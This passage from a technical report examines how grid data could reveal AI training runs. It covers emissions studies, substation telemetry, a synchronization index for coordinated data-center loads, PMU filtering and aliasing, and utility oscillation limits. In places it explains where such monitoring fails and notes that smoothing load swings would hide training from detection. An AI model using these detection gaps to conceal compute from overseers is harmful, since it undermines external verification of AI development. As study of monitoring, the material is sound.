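With this method, carbon dioxide emissions were about 24 times the expected level at the nearby Oklahoma plants in December 2021, and about 2.5 times the expected level at the Iowa plants in June 2023. Gas plants showed no comparable increase. But the Oklahoma result changes when Choi repeats the analysis in tons instead of logarithms. The increases are then significant in November, January and February but not in December.

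To check the size of the estimates in tons, the table converts the extra emissions into extra power. It uses the thesis's average emission rates for the nearby coal plants before training, which were about 1.0 metric ton of carbon dioxide per MWh in Oklahoma and 0.91 in Iowa.

| Site and month | Extra carbon dioxide, all nearby coal plants (metric tons) | Equivalent average power |
|---|---|---|
| Mayes County, November 2021 | 302,000 | 420 MW |
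| Mayes County, January 2022 | 227,000 | 310 MW |
| Mayes County, February 2022 | 259,000 | 390 MW |
| Council Bluffs, June 2023 | 315,000 | 480 MW |
| Council Bluffs, July 2023 | 479,000 | 710 MW |

These estimates are far too large to be the effect of the training runs. The previous section gave 1.35 kW per chip for an H100, which is a high estimate for a TPU v4. At that rate, all 9,000 chips in Oklahoma would draw about 12 MW, and the smallest Oklahoma estimate is 25 times that. For Council Bluffs, the thesis gives 100–300 MW as a plausible load for the entire data center, and the July estimate is more than twice the top of that range.

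Something else probably raised coal output. With only two or three plants in each group, a single plant returning from a long outage could account for much of the effect. Coal plants also run more when gas is expensive, as it was in late 2021, and the thesis does not list gas prices among its controls.

The Iowa baseline has problems too. It runs from January 2022 to April 2023, but Choi suggests that Gemini's training may have begun in January 2023. Golden and colleagues list West Des Moines, in the same utility's territory, as the training site for OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so some of its training may also fall within the baseline. Choi judges other new loads, including a Microsoft campus and more than 75 MW of cryptocurrency mining, too late or too small to explain the change.

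#### Many model releases at once

Golden and colleagues use release dates because training dates are mostly secret. They link each of 19 release events to AI data centers that the developer owns or uses. Using 35.6 million hourly observations, they compare fossil-fuel generators within 20 miles of those sites with generators elsewhere. They treat each release as a separate experiment with a comparison group that has no AI exposure at the time. They also adjust for weather and for the effect of fuel costs on electricity prices.

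Two months before a release, the average nearby generator produced 6.33 MWh more per hour than expected, which the paper attributes to training. Two months after, it produced 5.20 MWh more, which the paper attributes to inference. The average generator in the data produces 218 MW, so these are increases of 2–3%. The effect disappeared in placebo tests with random dates and random locations, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but these tests cannot rule out other changes near the real sites at the real times.

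The design also cannot easily separate the effect of training from an existing difference between the groups. Difference-in-differences relies on the two groups following similar trends before the event, and the paper says that significant differences before release would undermine its conclusions. It reports a test that found none, but it also treats the significant increase two months before release as evidence of training, and a period affected by training cannot serve as the baseline.

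Release dates are a weak guide to when models were trained. The paper dates GPT-3 to November 2021, when OpenAI removed the waiting list for its API, but OpenAI had published the model in May 2020. No model among the appendix's examples of verified information has both a confirmed training site and a training date. Golden and colleagues acknowledge that developers may train models at other companies' sites, and they interpret their estimates as averages across each company's AI data centers.

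Some of the other estimates are hard to reconcile. Restricting the analysis to confirmed training locations gives an effect of 74.19 MWh, more than ten times the main estimate, yet the paper describes this effect as weaker. The paper also estimates a 25% rise in wholesale prices in ComEd, the PJM zone around Chicago. It calculates price changes by dividing the percentage change in demand by the elasticity of supply. With its elasticity of 31.64 for the zone, a 25% price rise would require demand to increase by about 800%.

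### Dates and competing explanations

Without a reliable date for a training run, an analyst has to search the whole record, and a year has 8,760 hours. Even if forecast errors are normally distributed, about 24 of those hours will be more than three standard deviations from the forecast by chance. Release dates narrow the search only slightly, because developers spend varying amounts of time on testing and further training before releasing a model.

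A start date from the developer would help more. If a company declared that it would start a 200 MW run on a particular day in an area the size of Maine, hourly demand data could show whether a load of about that size appeared. In an area the size of Germany, the data could neither confirm nor contradict the declaration.

Even in a small area, the step would not identify the new load. EIA notes that large industrial plants, such as car factories, also tend to use electricity at a stable level throughout the day. A factory reopening could therefore look much like a data center starting a training run.

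Where data centers make up much of the load, a step in demand is more likely to come from one of them but harder to assign to a particular site, because several operators may add equipment in the same month. *Distribution and Management of Datacenter Load Decoupling* puts data centers' share of grid load at 25% in northern Virginia in 2023 and 24% in Ireland in 2024.

A fall in demand is also hard to interpret. Albustami, Taha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Center Load Reductions* that a sudden drop can come from a change in computing work or a switch to backup power, and that measurements at the site's grid connection cannot always distinguish the two. An hourly average also shrinks the drop from a ten-minute switch to backup power to a sixth of its size. When the electrical data are insufficient, Albustami and colleagues use workload data from the site to estimate how much of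 its load stayed connected, but the public demand series contain no workload data.

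## Substation telemetry and the control room

Public demand figures cover whole regions, but the utility that supplies a data center also has readings from the substation that feeds it, usually updated every few seconds. These readings reach the utility's control room through SCADA and show operators how much power the site draws, how quickly its load changes and whether it has disconnected. They can also show a training job stopping and restarting. The power swings within each training iteration are harder to recover, because the readings are infrequent and different substations do not take them at exactly the same moment.

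### From the transducer to the regional operator

Telemetry starts with instrument transformers like those that feed a billing meter. A transducer, protective relay or meter converts their output into readings of active power, reactive power and voltage. A remote terminal unit (RTU), a small computer in the substation, collects these readings and the position of each circuit breaker, the switch that disconnects a line or transformer. The utility's control center polls, or scans, the RTU at regular intervals and sends the results to its energy management system, the software that estimates the state of the grid and raises alarms. In an RTO area, the utility forwards many of the readings to the RTO, normally over ICCP, a standard link between control centers.

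Each step adds error. PJM (2025) gives guideline accuracies for the lines that connect its area to its neighbors: 0.3% of full scale for the voltage transformer, 0.5% for the current transformer, and 0.25% each for the transducer and the RTU. PJM's rule for combining errors gives

√(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.68%

PJM allows an error of 5% in general telemetry, which probably includes most readings of a load. This is five times its limit for billing and amounts to 7.5 MW on a 150 MW site.

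*Power System Steady-State Estimation Revisited* (2025) models the substation's control cables as a source of bias, which shifts every reading in the same direction and so does not average out. It also allows for data that the network delays or loses. In Western Australia, AEMO's *Standard for Power System Data Communications* generally treats data loss lasting more than 60 seconds as a critical outage. At one reading every four seconds, that is a gap of 15 readings.

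### Scan rates and time skew

An RTO may receive slower data than the utility does. PJM requires a scan at least every four seconds for lines to neighboring areas and at least every ten seconds for general telemetry. Polling faster does not help if an earlier step is slow, since a meter that updates every ten seconds returns the same value to every poll between updates.

The control room receives some values only when they change. According to *Dynamic Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in the Electrical Grid* (2020), PJM received breaker positions on change and power readings every ten seconds, while New England's RTO updated breaker positions every four seconds. An RTU can also send a power reading only when the value has changed by more than a set amount, called a deadband. With a deadband of 5 MW, a load that moves between 148 and 152 MW appears as a flat line.

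Readings also differ in age. *Modeling of SCADA and PMU Measurement Chains* (2023) distinguishes three delays. Latency is the time a reading takes to arrive, time skew is the difference between scan times in the same data set, and buffer time is the wait before the control center uses the data. PJM sets no limit on latency. In many SCADA systems, the time stamp records when a reading arrived, not when the RTU took it.

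A one-second skew in a site's record hardly matters for a load that changes over minutes, but it matters for a training load. At an iteration frequency of 0.3 Hz, a cycle lasts 3.3 seconds, so the skew shifts the record by almost a third of a cycle. If two sites have sinusoidal swings that coincide exactly, their true correlation is 1, but skewing one record by a second gives a measured correlation of cos(2π × 0.3 × 1) ≈ −0.31, as if their loads tended to move in opposite directions.

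Aliasing can distort the same swing even at a single site. Readings every second show it at the right frequency, but readings every four seconds show a false cycle of 20 seconds. Readings every ten seconds fall at the same point in the cycle each time, so the swing does not appear in the data.

### Which readings belong to one customer

A large campus often has its own substation at the end of a dedicated line, so the reading on that line is the campus's load minus any behind-the-meter generation. A smaller data center may share a transformer with other customers, and the transformer reading then gives only the combined load. Each feeder, a medium-voltage line leaving the substation, may have its own reading, but this isolates a data center only if the feeder serves no other customers.

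Some campuses connect partway along a transmission line that also carries power to other places. Without a meter on the campus's own connection, the utility has to calculate the load by subtracting one line reading from another. If 600 MW enters from one side and 450 MW leaves on the other, the campus draws 150 MW. With a 5% error in each reading, the combined error is √(30² + 22.5²) = 37.5 MW, a quarter of the campus's load. Time skew adds to the error if the flow changes between the two readings.

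The RTO may have less detail than the utility, as PJM acknowledges for equipment near distribution voltages. To close such gaps, NERC recommends that grid operators receive real-time active power, reactive power and voltage for each large load. These readings would still combine the loads of all the tenants in a rented building.

The energy management system uses state estimation to reconcile readings that disagree and to fill in missing ones. It looks for the voltages and angles across the network, x, that minimize

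Σ (z_i − h_i(x))² / σ_i²

where z_i is a reading, h_i(x) is the value that the laws of circuits would give for that reading, and σ_i is its expected error. If the lines into a substation carry 150 MW but the data center's own reading is 90 MW, the estimator cannot fit both. PJM uses large differences between measured and estimated values to find faulty telemetry, and it can give a suspect reading less weight. A separate check compares breaker positions with currents, because current cannot flow through an open breaker.

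When a data center's load changes quickly, readings taken a few seconds apart can disagree even if no equipment is faulty, because they describe different loads. *Uncertainty Error Modeling for Non-Linear State Estimation With Unsynchronized SCADA and μPMU* (2022) simulated scans every one, two and four seconds. Adjusting the measurement weights over time to allow for unsynchronized readings reduced the cumulative estimation error by about 38% when the time skew was moderate.

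### What operators can see of a data center

SCADA shows brief load changes that a billing meter averages out. In the earlier example, a six-minute crash that cut a site's load by 80 MW lowered its 15-minute reading by only 32 MW. A four-second SCADA scan would take about 90 readings during the same interruption and show the full 80 MW drop. The table shows what breaker positions add.

| Event | What SCADA shows | What remains uncertain |
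|---|---|---|
| A training job crashes and restarts | Power falls for minutes and returns, with breakers closed | Whether the cause was the job, maintenance or a fault in the building |
| A load transfer | Power falls within one or two scans, with the utility's breakers closed | How much the site still consumes on backup power |
| The utility's breaker opens | The breaker position changes and power falls to zero | How long the site can run on backup power |
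| The site reconnects | Power returns all at once or in steps | When the next step will come |

Operators may not see the voltage dip that triggered a load transfer. If SCADA scans every four seconds, a dip lasting a tenth of a second has only a one-in-40 chance of coinciding with a scan. SCADA may also record a fast ramp as a single step, which hides its shape. NERC notes that large loads can change by hundreds of megawatts in seconds.

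Reconnection can be as difficult for operators as the original loss of load. A site may stay off the grid for minutes or hours. In the meantime, the operator may shut down power plants to balance the lower demand, so there may not be enough generation ready when the load returns. NERC therefore recommends that control rooms display each large load's status and ramp rate, and that sites provide demand forecasts for five minutes to seven days ahead.

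NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert to utilities and grid operators, after finding in a survey that most of them had inadequate procedures for such loads. NERC asks transmission owners to test SCADA readings before a site connects and to check afterwards that everyone involved has consistent data. It also asks planners to find out what the site is for, such as AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, with percentages for mixed use. A utility may therefore learn from the customer's declaration that a site trains AI models, without having to infer it from telemetry. NERC calls these actions essential, but there is no penalty for not taking them.

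### Why single-site alarms miss coordinated changes

Most alarms in an energy management system compare one quantity at one place with a limit, such as the current on a line with the line's rating. If three data centers each have an alarm for a change of 50 MW and all three drop by 40 MW at once, the grid loses 120 MW of load without setting off any of those alarms. Operators would notice the imbalance between supply and demand, but no alarm would link it to the three sites.

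Coordination also makes the total load more variable, as it does for servers within one site. If the load at each of three sites has a standard deviation of 10 MW, the standard deviation of their total is 17 MW when the sites vary independently and 30 MW when they move together. Operators hold reserve generation to cover this variation, and they may hold too little if they assume the sites are independent.

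According to NERC, when several data centers share a computing job, low voltage at one of them can interrupt the job and suddenly reduce demand at all of them, including sites where the voltage was normal. NERC says this cause of demand loss is not well documented. Control-room records of mass disconnections, the subject of a later section, mostly concern sites that reacted to the same voltage dip.

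### The Synchronization Index

In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect coordinated changes in load using readings that utilities already collect. They assume that a training job spread over several campuses will make the load at their substations rise and fall together.

They begin by subtracting each site's recent average from its active power, to remove slow changes:

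ΔP_i(t) = P_i(t) − (1/T_d) Σ P_i(t − ℓΔt), for ℓ = 0 to T_d − 1

Here P_i is the power at substation i, Δt is the time between readings and T_d is the number of readings in the average. With one reading a second, they use T_d = 30. They then divide each result by the site's standard deviation in an earlier baseline period, which puts large and small sites on the same scale.

The next step is a covariance matrix, calculated from the latest W readings and updated with every scan:

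C = [1/(W − 1)] Σ (p − p̄)(p − p̄)ᵀ

The vector p holds the scaled fluctuations of all N sites at one moment, and p̄ is its average over the window, with W = 30. The diagonal entries of C measure how much each site varies, and the other entries measure how closely each pair of sites moves together. If every site varies as much as it did in the baseline period, C is a table of correlations.

The eigenvectors of C are separate patterns of joint movement. Each has an eigenvalue, λ, which measures how much of the total variation follows that pattern. The Synchronization Index is the largest eigenvalue's share of the total:

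SI = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)

SI cannot fall below 1/N, which is its value when all sites vary equally and independently. It reaches 1 when all sites are perfectly correlated. If every pair of sites has the same correlation ρ, then SI = [1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test turns the index into an alarm by keeping a running total:

S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + SI_k − μ₀ − κ)

Here μ₀ is the normal level of the index and κ is an allowance for small rises. The alarm starts when S exceeds a threshold, h. A sustained rise in the index eventually triggers it, though a brief one may not. Chaudhary and colleagues set μ₀ = 0.516, κ = 0.05 and h = 1.0 in their test, so S grows only while the index is above 0.566.

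Finally, the eigenvector for λ₁ shows which sites are involved. Its squared entries are the sites' participations, which add up to 1.

The table covers three substations that vary equally. The last column is for the case where S starts at zero and the index has already reached the value shown.

| Correlations | Eigenvalues | SI | Participation | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | No dominant pattern | Never |
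| Two sites at 0.9, third independent | 1.9, 1, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 15 s |
| All pairs at 0.6 | 2.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.73 | One-third each | 6 s |
| All pairs at 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 1 | One-third each | 3 s |

### The test on a simulated grid

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on a real-time simulation of the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard model based on the New England grid. They placed AI loads of 200–250 MW at three buses. A companion study, *Modal Analysis of Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data Center-Dominated Power Systems* (2026), uses the same buses because several lines separate them, so any shared movement should come from the computing rather than their proximity. The simulated sites ran at 0.3 iterations per second and shared a 20-second cooling cycle. An 800-second run with one reading per second gave 770 overlapping windows.

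A window counted as part of an episode if the correlation between any two sites was stronger than 0.60. This produced 668 normal windows and 102 episode windows, which were grouped into 13 episodes. The area under the curve was 0.851, which means a randomly chosen episode window had a higher index than a randomly chosen normal one about 85% of the time.

The alarm did less well. It was on in about 53 of the episode windows (52.0%) and about 139 of the normal ones (20.8%), so nearly three-quarters of the alarm time was false. At the 20.8% rate, a control room would have about five hours of false alarms in a normal day. The method found 5 of the 13 episodes and missed the other eight, which lasted three to eight seconds.

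Even these results are hard to interpret. The labels come from the same covariance matrix as the index, so the test mostly measures whether two summaries of that matrix agree. It does not check the alarms against the times when the simulated sites began communicating together, which the simulation could have supplied. Lengthening the window from 10 to 50 seconds raised the area under the curve but reduced the number of labeled episodes to two.

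The two summaries can also give different results. If all three pairs have a correlation of 0.55, the window counts as normal, yet the index is 0.70 and the running total grows. This may explain why the average detection delay was 1.8 seconds, even though the maximum index of 1 takes three seconds to raise the total from zero to the threshold. One detected episode lasted a single second, so the total must have been growing before the episode officially began.

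Chaudhary and colleagues say that the method needs no labeled data, but they chose the threshold near the value that best balanced hits and false alarms, and finding that value requires labels. They leave a proper test with separate calibration data to future work.

The shared cooling cycle raised the index's median in normal windows to about 0.52, compared with a floor of 0.33. Subtracting a 30-second average hardly reduces a 20-second cycle, so most of it remained in the data. The cooling systems at three real sites would not normally run in step, so the baseline on a real grid could be quite different.

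The index can also rise when only one site changes. Because the scaling uses an earlier baseline, if one site's variance triples while the other two stay the same, the eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 1, and the index is 0.60. That is high enough to raise an alarm eventually, even though no two sites are moving together. Something similar probably happened in one of the reported episodes, where a single bus had a participation of 0.732. If all three sites had varied equally, no participation could have exceeded two-thirds.

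The simulated workload raises further doubts. The paper describes communication as a spike in power that lasts 10–30 seconds, but at 0.3 iterations per second a whole iteration takes only 3.3 seconds. Choukse and colleagues measured a drop in power during communication on real hardware. The direction of the change does not affect the index as long as power at all the sites moves the same way, but the timing affects which scan rates and windows would work.

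All three sites ran training workloads throughout the simulation. The normal windows were times when their loads were not strongly correlated, so the test does not show whether the index can distinguish training from inference or ordinary cloud computing. A training run at a single site would involve no coordination between sites for the method to detect.

Nobody has yet reported testing the method on field data, where time skew, deadbands and missing readings would affect the correlations. The method would also need faster telemetry than some grid operators receive. PJM accepts a ten-second scan for general telemetry. At that rate, a 30-reading window would cover five minutes, but half of the simulated episodes lasted five seconds or less.

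## Phasor measurement units and waveform recorders

SCADA readings arrive too slowly to follow the power swing within a training iteration. Many substations also have phasor measurement units (PMUs), which can follow it, and waveform recorders, which can capture oscillations too fast for a PMU. Both measure the same voltages and currents, but a PMU filters and condenses them before reporting. That processing hardly affects a swing at the usual pace of training iterations, but it can hide or disguise a faster one.

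### How a PMU measures a phasor

The voltage on a power line is close to a pure wave:

v(t) = √2 V cos(2πf₀t + φ)

Here f₀ is the grid frequency, V is the root-mean-square voltage and φ is the voltage's angle relative to a reference wave set by a satellite clock. A phasor keeps only V and φ, and is written V∠φ. All PMUs use the same reference, so an analyst can compare angles from substations hundreds of miles apart. This requires accurate timing, since a one-millisecond clock error shifts the angle of a 60 Hz wave by 21.6 degrees.

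A PMU first samples the waveform, for example 960 times a second, or 16 times per cycle. It then multiplies the samples by a 60 Hz reference wave, which turns the 60 Hz part of the signal into a constant, and takes a weighted average over a short window. Chatterjee and colleagues give the reference method from the international standard:

X[i] = (√2/G) Σ x[i+k] W[k] e^(−j2πf₀(i+k)/f_s)

The samples are x, the sampling rate is f_s, and the weights are W, which sum to G. The result is a complex number that contains the phasor's magnitude and angle. The PMU time-stamps each result and sends 30, 60 or 120 a second. The receiving software can then calculate active power from the voltage and current phasors.

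The standard measures accuracy by total vector error, the distance between the estimated and true phasors as a fraction of the true phasor's magnitude. The limit is 1% for a steady signal and 3% for an oscillating one (Chatterjee, 2026, *PMU Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*).

### Sidebands and filter classes

When a load swings at a frequency Δf, the size of its current rises and falls at the same pace. In the waveform, this is equivalent to adding two smaller waves, called sidebands, on either side of the grid frequency:

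i(t) = √2 I [cos(2πf₀t) + (k/2) cos(2π(f₀ + Δf)t) + (k/2) cos(2π(f₀ − Δf)t)]

Here k is the size of the swing relative to the average current. A 10 Hz swing therefore produces sidebands at 50 and 70 Hz. The PMU's weighted average acts as a filter that passes 60 Hz in full and generally weakens other frequencies more the further they are from it. If the filter passes a fraction A(Δf) of each sideband, the swing in the PMU's output is A(Δf) times the true swing.

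The standard defines two classes of PMU. P class is for uses that need a fast response, such as protection, and M class is for those that need better rejection of unwanted frequencies. The table describes the standard's reference filter for each. Manufacturers may use their own designs if they meet the same accuracy requirements.

| | P class | M class |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the averaging window | About 2 cycles (0.03 s) at any reporting rate | About 19 cycles (0.32 s) at 30 reports a second, 10 cycles (0.17 s) at 60, and 4 cycles (0.07 s) at 120 |
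| Fastest swing for which the standard guarantees a 3% error or less | 2 Hz | 5 Hz |

The P-class weights form a triangle two cycles long, which gives approximately

A(Δf) = [sin(πΔf/60) / (πΔf/60)]²

This filter keeps 99.9% of a 1 Hz swing, 98% of a 5 Hz swing and 68% of a 20 Hz swing. The M-class filter is flatter up to about 5 Hz and then falls more steeply. Its effect also depends on the reporting rate. It removes almost 40% of a 10 Hz swing at 30 reports a second, about 10% at 60 and almost nothing at 120.

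The frequency range that the standard guarantees extends to a tenth of the reporting rate or 2 Hz, whichever is lower, for P class, and to a fifth of the rate or 5 Hz, whichever is lower, for M class. Both classes reach their caps by 30 reports a second, so a higher rate does not widen the guaranteed range. Manufacturers can declare a wider range, but few do.

Most training iterations fall within these limits, so a PMU of either class at the delivery point should record a 0.5 Hz training swing at very nearly its true size. PMUs are less reliable for the faster ripples inside the computing phase.

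The Arbiter 1133A, a commercial PMU, lets its user choose among several filters, all with a 0.1-second window. One barely weakens oscillations up to 10 Hz, while most of the others noticeably weaken those above 2 Hz. Two 1133As can therefore report different amplitudes for the same oscillation if their owners chose different filters.

### The Texas oscillation of October 2024

According to Yazdanpanah (2025), in *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads*, the load of a large cryptocurrency mine in Texas began to oscillate on July 24, 2024, with swings of about 40 MW in the site's telemetry. On October 25, a fault recorder at the site's grid connection captured the oscillation in detail, but data from a PMU at the same point looked very different. The fault recorder took 20 samples per cycle, or 1,200 a second. Chatterjee and colleagues give the rate as about 120 a second, which would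 be too slow to record a 60 Hz waveform properly.

| | PMU | Fault recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 30 reports a second | 1,200 samples a second |
| Frequency of the oscillation | About 7.5 Hz | About 23 Hz |
| Size from peak to peak | About 25 MW | About 50 MW |

The false frequency follows from the reporting rate. At 30 reports per second, a 22.5 Hz oscillation completes three-quarters of a cycle between reports. In the data, this looks the same as moving back one-quarter of a cycle, so the data show an oscillation of 30 × ¼ = 7.5 Hz. By the aliasing formula given earlier, a true frequency of exactly 23 Hz would appear at 7 Hz, so the two records agree to within the rounding of the published figures.

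The PMU data alone could not have revealed the true frequency, because oscillations at 7.5, 22.5, 37.5 and 52.5 Hz all look the same at 30 reports a second. A second stream at 60 reports a second would have narrowed the four possibilities to two, because oscillations at 22.5 and 37.5 Hz both appear at 22.5 Hz in that stream, while those at 7.5 and 52.5 Hz appear at 7.5 Hz.

Filtering explains why the swing looks smaller in the PMU data. The reference P-class filter passes about 60% of a 23 Hz swing, which would reduce the original 50 MW to about 30 MW. The M-class filter for 30 reports a second would have removed almost all of it, so the PMU was probably using a filter closer to P-class. The published PMU readings also vary. Chatterjee and colleagues gave a figure of 15–20 MW in slides for an earlier webinar.

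*Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* (Fan, Yazdanpanah et al., 2026) reports that the oscillation began when demand reached about 320 MW and subsided as demand fell. A detailed simulation of the power electronics closely matched the fault recorder's data. In *Large Loads and Their Impact on the Grid*, Eric Meier (2025) writes that ERCOT traced the problem to old firmware in some of the site's equipment and limited the site's load until the owner updated the firmware. He adds that SCADA was too slow to reveal the oscillation. The 40 MW swings in the telemetry were therefore probably aliased too, and ERCOT could tell from them that there was a problem, but not what it was.

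Aliasing could also make faulty equipment look like AI training. In data with 30 reports a second, a converter's 29.5 Hz oscillation would appear at 0.5 Hz, a plausible frequency for training iterations, unless the PMU's filters removed it. Data from a waveform recorder, or from a PMU with a higher reporting rate, could distinguish the two.

### Laboratory tests of PMUs

In an April 2026 study for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Chatterjee and colleagues measured how much PMUs understate the size of an oscillation. They first used a simulated waveform with sidebands at 40 and 80 Hz, equivalent to a 20 Hz voltage swing. The standard's M-class method, at 60 reports a second, gave the correct frequency but reduced the swing from 25% of normal voltage to 5%.

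They then tested a commercial PMU. A real-time simulator generated a 60 Hz voltage that swung at a chosen frequency, an amplifier raised it to the level the PMU requires, and the PMU sent its phasors back to the simulator. They repeated the test for both filter classes and two reporting rates, using a six-cycle window for the M class.

| True frequency | P class, 60 reports a second | M class, 60 reports a second | P class, 30 reports a second | M class, 30 reports a second |
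|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| 8 Hz | 9% lost | 9% lost | Very little lost | More lost than in P class |
| 15 Hz | Partly lost | More lost than in P class | Not visible | Not visible |
| 27 Hz | 72% lost | Nearly all lost | Not visible | Not visible |

At 30 reports a second, the 15 and 27 Hz swings did not appear in this PMU's output, whereas the PMU in Texas showed a 23 Hz oscillation at a false frequency. PMUs have anti-aliasing filters to remove swings above the Nyquist limit, and some evidently do this better than others. A missing oscillation is easier to overlook than one at a false frequency, which prompts an investigation.

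An operator who knew a PMU's filter could correct for the loss by dividing the reported swing by A(Δf), but most manufacturers keep their filter designs secret. The standard's reference filter is a poor substitute. At 27 Hz, the reference P-class filter passes about 49% of a swing, while the commercial PMU passed 28%. That PMU would show a 10 MW swing as 2.8 MW, and dividing by 0.49 would correct this only to 5.7 MW. A laboratory can measure the right factor for each model by repeating tests like these, but even that factor cannot recover a swing that the filter has removed almost completely.

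The tests used noise-free artificial signals and one commercial PMU model, so the percentages will differ for other PMUs. They also left out the substation's instrument transformers, though Chatterjee expects these to have only a minor effect at these frequencies.

### Proposed limits on power swings

Grid companies have started to limit how much a large load may oscillate, mainly to protect power plants. The shaft that connects a turbine to its generator twists slightly as power changes, and it has natural frequencies at which it twists much more. Repeated swings in load near one of those frequencies can fatigue the metal. ERCOT (2026) cites the 1970 shaft failure at the Mohave power plant as an example. Slow swings can also amplify natural oscillations between distant parts of the grid.

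The table compares four sets of limits. American Transmission Company (ATC) owns transmission lines in the upper Midwest, and the Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO) runs the grid in that Canadian province. The Long Island figures come from PSEG Long Island's *Performance Requirements for Large Loads Connected to the LIPA System* (2026).

| Company | Limit | What PMUs can verify |
|---|---|---|
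| ATC | 25 MW from peak to peak for oscillations above 0.1 Hz, and 25 MW for repeated changes within less than 5 seconds | Swings up to about 5 Hz; faster ones may read low |
| ERCOT (proposed) | 10 MW from peak to peak within any 5 seconds, for swings of 0.1–55 Hz | The slow end of the range only |
| AESO | 16 kW of change in 100 milliseconds, and ±160 kW for faster oscillations below the grid frequency | Very little, because the limits are so small |
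| PSEG Long Island, 0.1–5 Hz | 10 MW in any two neighboring frequency bands and 20 MW in total, each measured from the average to the peak | Similar results in practice, but the rules require other data |
| PSEG Long Island, 5–55 Hz | 3.5 MW in any two neighboring frequency bands, measured from the average to the peak | Not reliable, and the rules require waveform data |

The figures are not directly comparable, because PSEG Long Island measures a swing from its average to its peak, while the ATC and ERCOT limits cover the full range from trough to peak. For a smooth swing, 3.5 MW by PSEG Long Island's method equals 7 MW by ERCOT's.

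The Alberta limits are much tighter. For a 100 MW site, 160 kW is 0.16% of the load, while the PMU standard allows a 1% error even in steady state. Constant errors would cancel out of a measured swing, but the remaining errors may still be too large in a PMU that meets the standard. An M-class PMU reporting 30 times a second also averages over a window three times as long as the 100 milliseconds in the rule. AESO may adjust its limits after detailed studies of a site.

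ERCOT's measurement requirements became stricter as its proposal developed. In February 2026, ERCOT (2026) called for high-resolution instruments such as PMUs. It also specified that the limit applied to repeated swings, so an occasional step of more than 10 MW would not violate it. In April, Zhang and Rose (2026) warned in *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement* that 30 PMU reports a second might not be enough. By June, the wording in *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) required a calculation from instantaneous voltages and currents that did not significantly weaken any frequency from 0.1 to 55 Hz. An ordinary PMU cannot meet that condition, since the reference P-class filter passes less than 1% of a 55 Hz swing.

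PSEG Long Island sets out its calculation in the most detail. For the faster range, an instrument must measure power at least 600 times a second from the voltage and current on each phase:

P(t) = V_a(t)I_a(t) + V_b(t)I_b(t) + V_c(t)I_c(t)

A Fourier transform then splits each second of data into frequency bands 1 Hz wide, and the utility averages the swing in each band over 10 seconds. For the slower range, each transform covers 10 seconds of data, with bands of 0.1 Hz and a 60-second average. The limit is meant to restrict accumulated wear on the shafts, so the utility uses averages to keep a single brief spike from breaking it.

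Chatterjee and colleagues applied the faster test to a simulated 20 Hz oscillation of 4.8 MW. With waveform data, the result exceeded the 3.5 MW limit. With P-class PMU data at 120 reports a second, it stayed below the limit, so a site that broke the rule would have appeared to comply. This matches the filter formula, which predicts 3.3 MW (68% of 4.8 MW). For a 1 Hz oscillation, the two kinds of data gave almost identical results.

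The cluster described earlier, which alternates between 100 and 70 MW, has a 30 MW swing, or about 15 MW on Long Island's measure. At an iteration frequency of 0.5 Hz, it would exceed all four companies' limits, so its operator would have to smooth the swing or obtain an exception. Smoothing would make training harder to detect at the delivery point, although a PMU could still detect a swing just below ERCOT's limit.

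The Long Island rules also require owners to disclose in writing any process that makes demand rise and fall by more than 5% of the site's maximum within ten minutes, including the size, frequency range and shape of the variation. Owners must also describe significant changes to the facility 60 days in advance, including changes to computing algorithms that could affect its performance on the grid. A utility could learn from these documents how a training job's demand varies before its instruments record the variation.

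Limits on individual sites do not fully control the combined effect of several. Zhang and Rose warn that demand from data centers may vary together and cause a larger swing across the grid. PSEG Long Island applies its limits to each site and to the combined load of sites that fluctuate in step. Its example is two 15 MW loads with synchronized demand, which together exceed its 20 MW threshold for a large load.

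### Triggered, continuous and hybrid recording

Most waveform recorders record only after a trigger, such as a sudden drop in voltage, and keep the recording at the substation until an engineer retrieves it. This works well for short faults, but the power swings from a training job are part of the site's normal operation and may never set off a trigger. Engineers can add a trigger for oscillations, though Chatterjee says this is usually difficult. Most power-quality meters cannot separate power swings into narrow enough frequency bands to be a ready substitute.

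A second option is to record continuously and send all the data to a central server. The table estimates the data volume for one delivery point, assuming three voltages and three currents, four bytes per waveform sample and eight bytes per phasor.

| Record | Rate | Data per day |
|---|---|---|
| PMU | 30 reports a second | 0.12 GB |
| Waveform, 16 samples per cycle | 960 samples a second | 2.0 GB |
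| Waveform, 64 samples per cycle | 3,840 samples a second | 8.0 GB |

These amounts are easy to store for one data center but add up quickly across a grid. In a pilot by Dominion Energy, 66 substations recording at 16 samples per cycle produced about 3.9 TB a day, or 59 GB per substation. The per-substation figure is about 30 times the estimate for one delivery point, presumably because each substation monitors many lines. Moving a day's data to central servers took several hours, even over gigabit-per-second links.

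Hybrid systems avoid most of this traffic. The recorder runs continuously at the substation and sends a waveform segment only when something unusual happens. In some newer designs, a local computer also calculates the site's power, looks for oscillations in chosen frequency bands and reports only their frequency, size and duration. Such a system could track a steady power swing from AI training for weeks over existing communication links. However, engineers could check for an unexpected cause later only if the substation also kept the original waveforms.

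Data-center operators can run the same analysis on the feeders inside a site, and this could show which building an oscillation comes from. Finding the source among separate sites on the grid requires other methods, which a later section covers.

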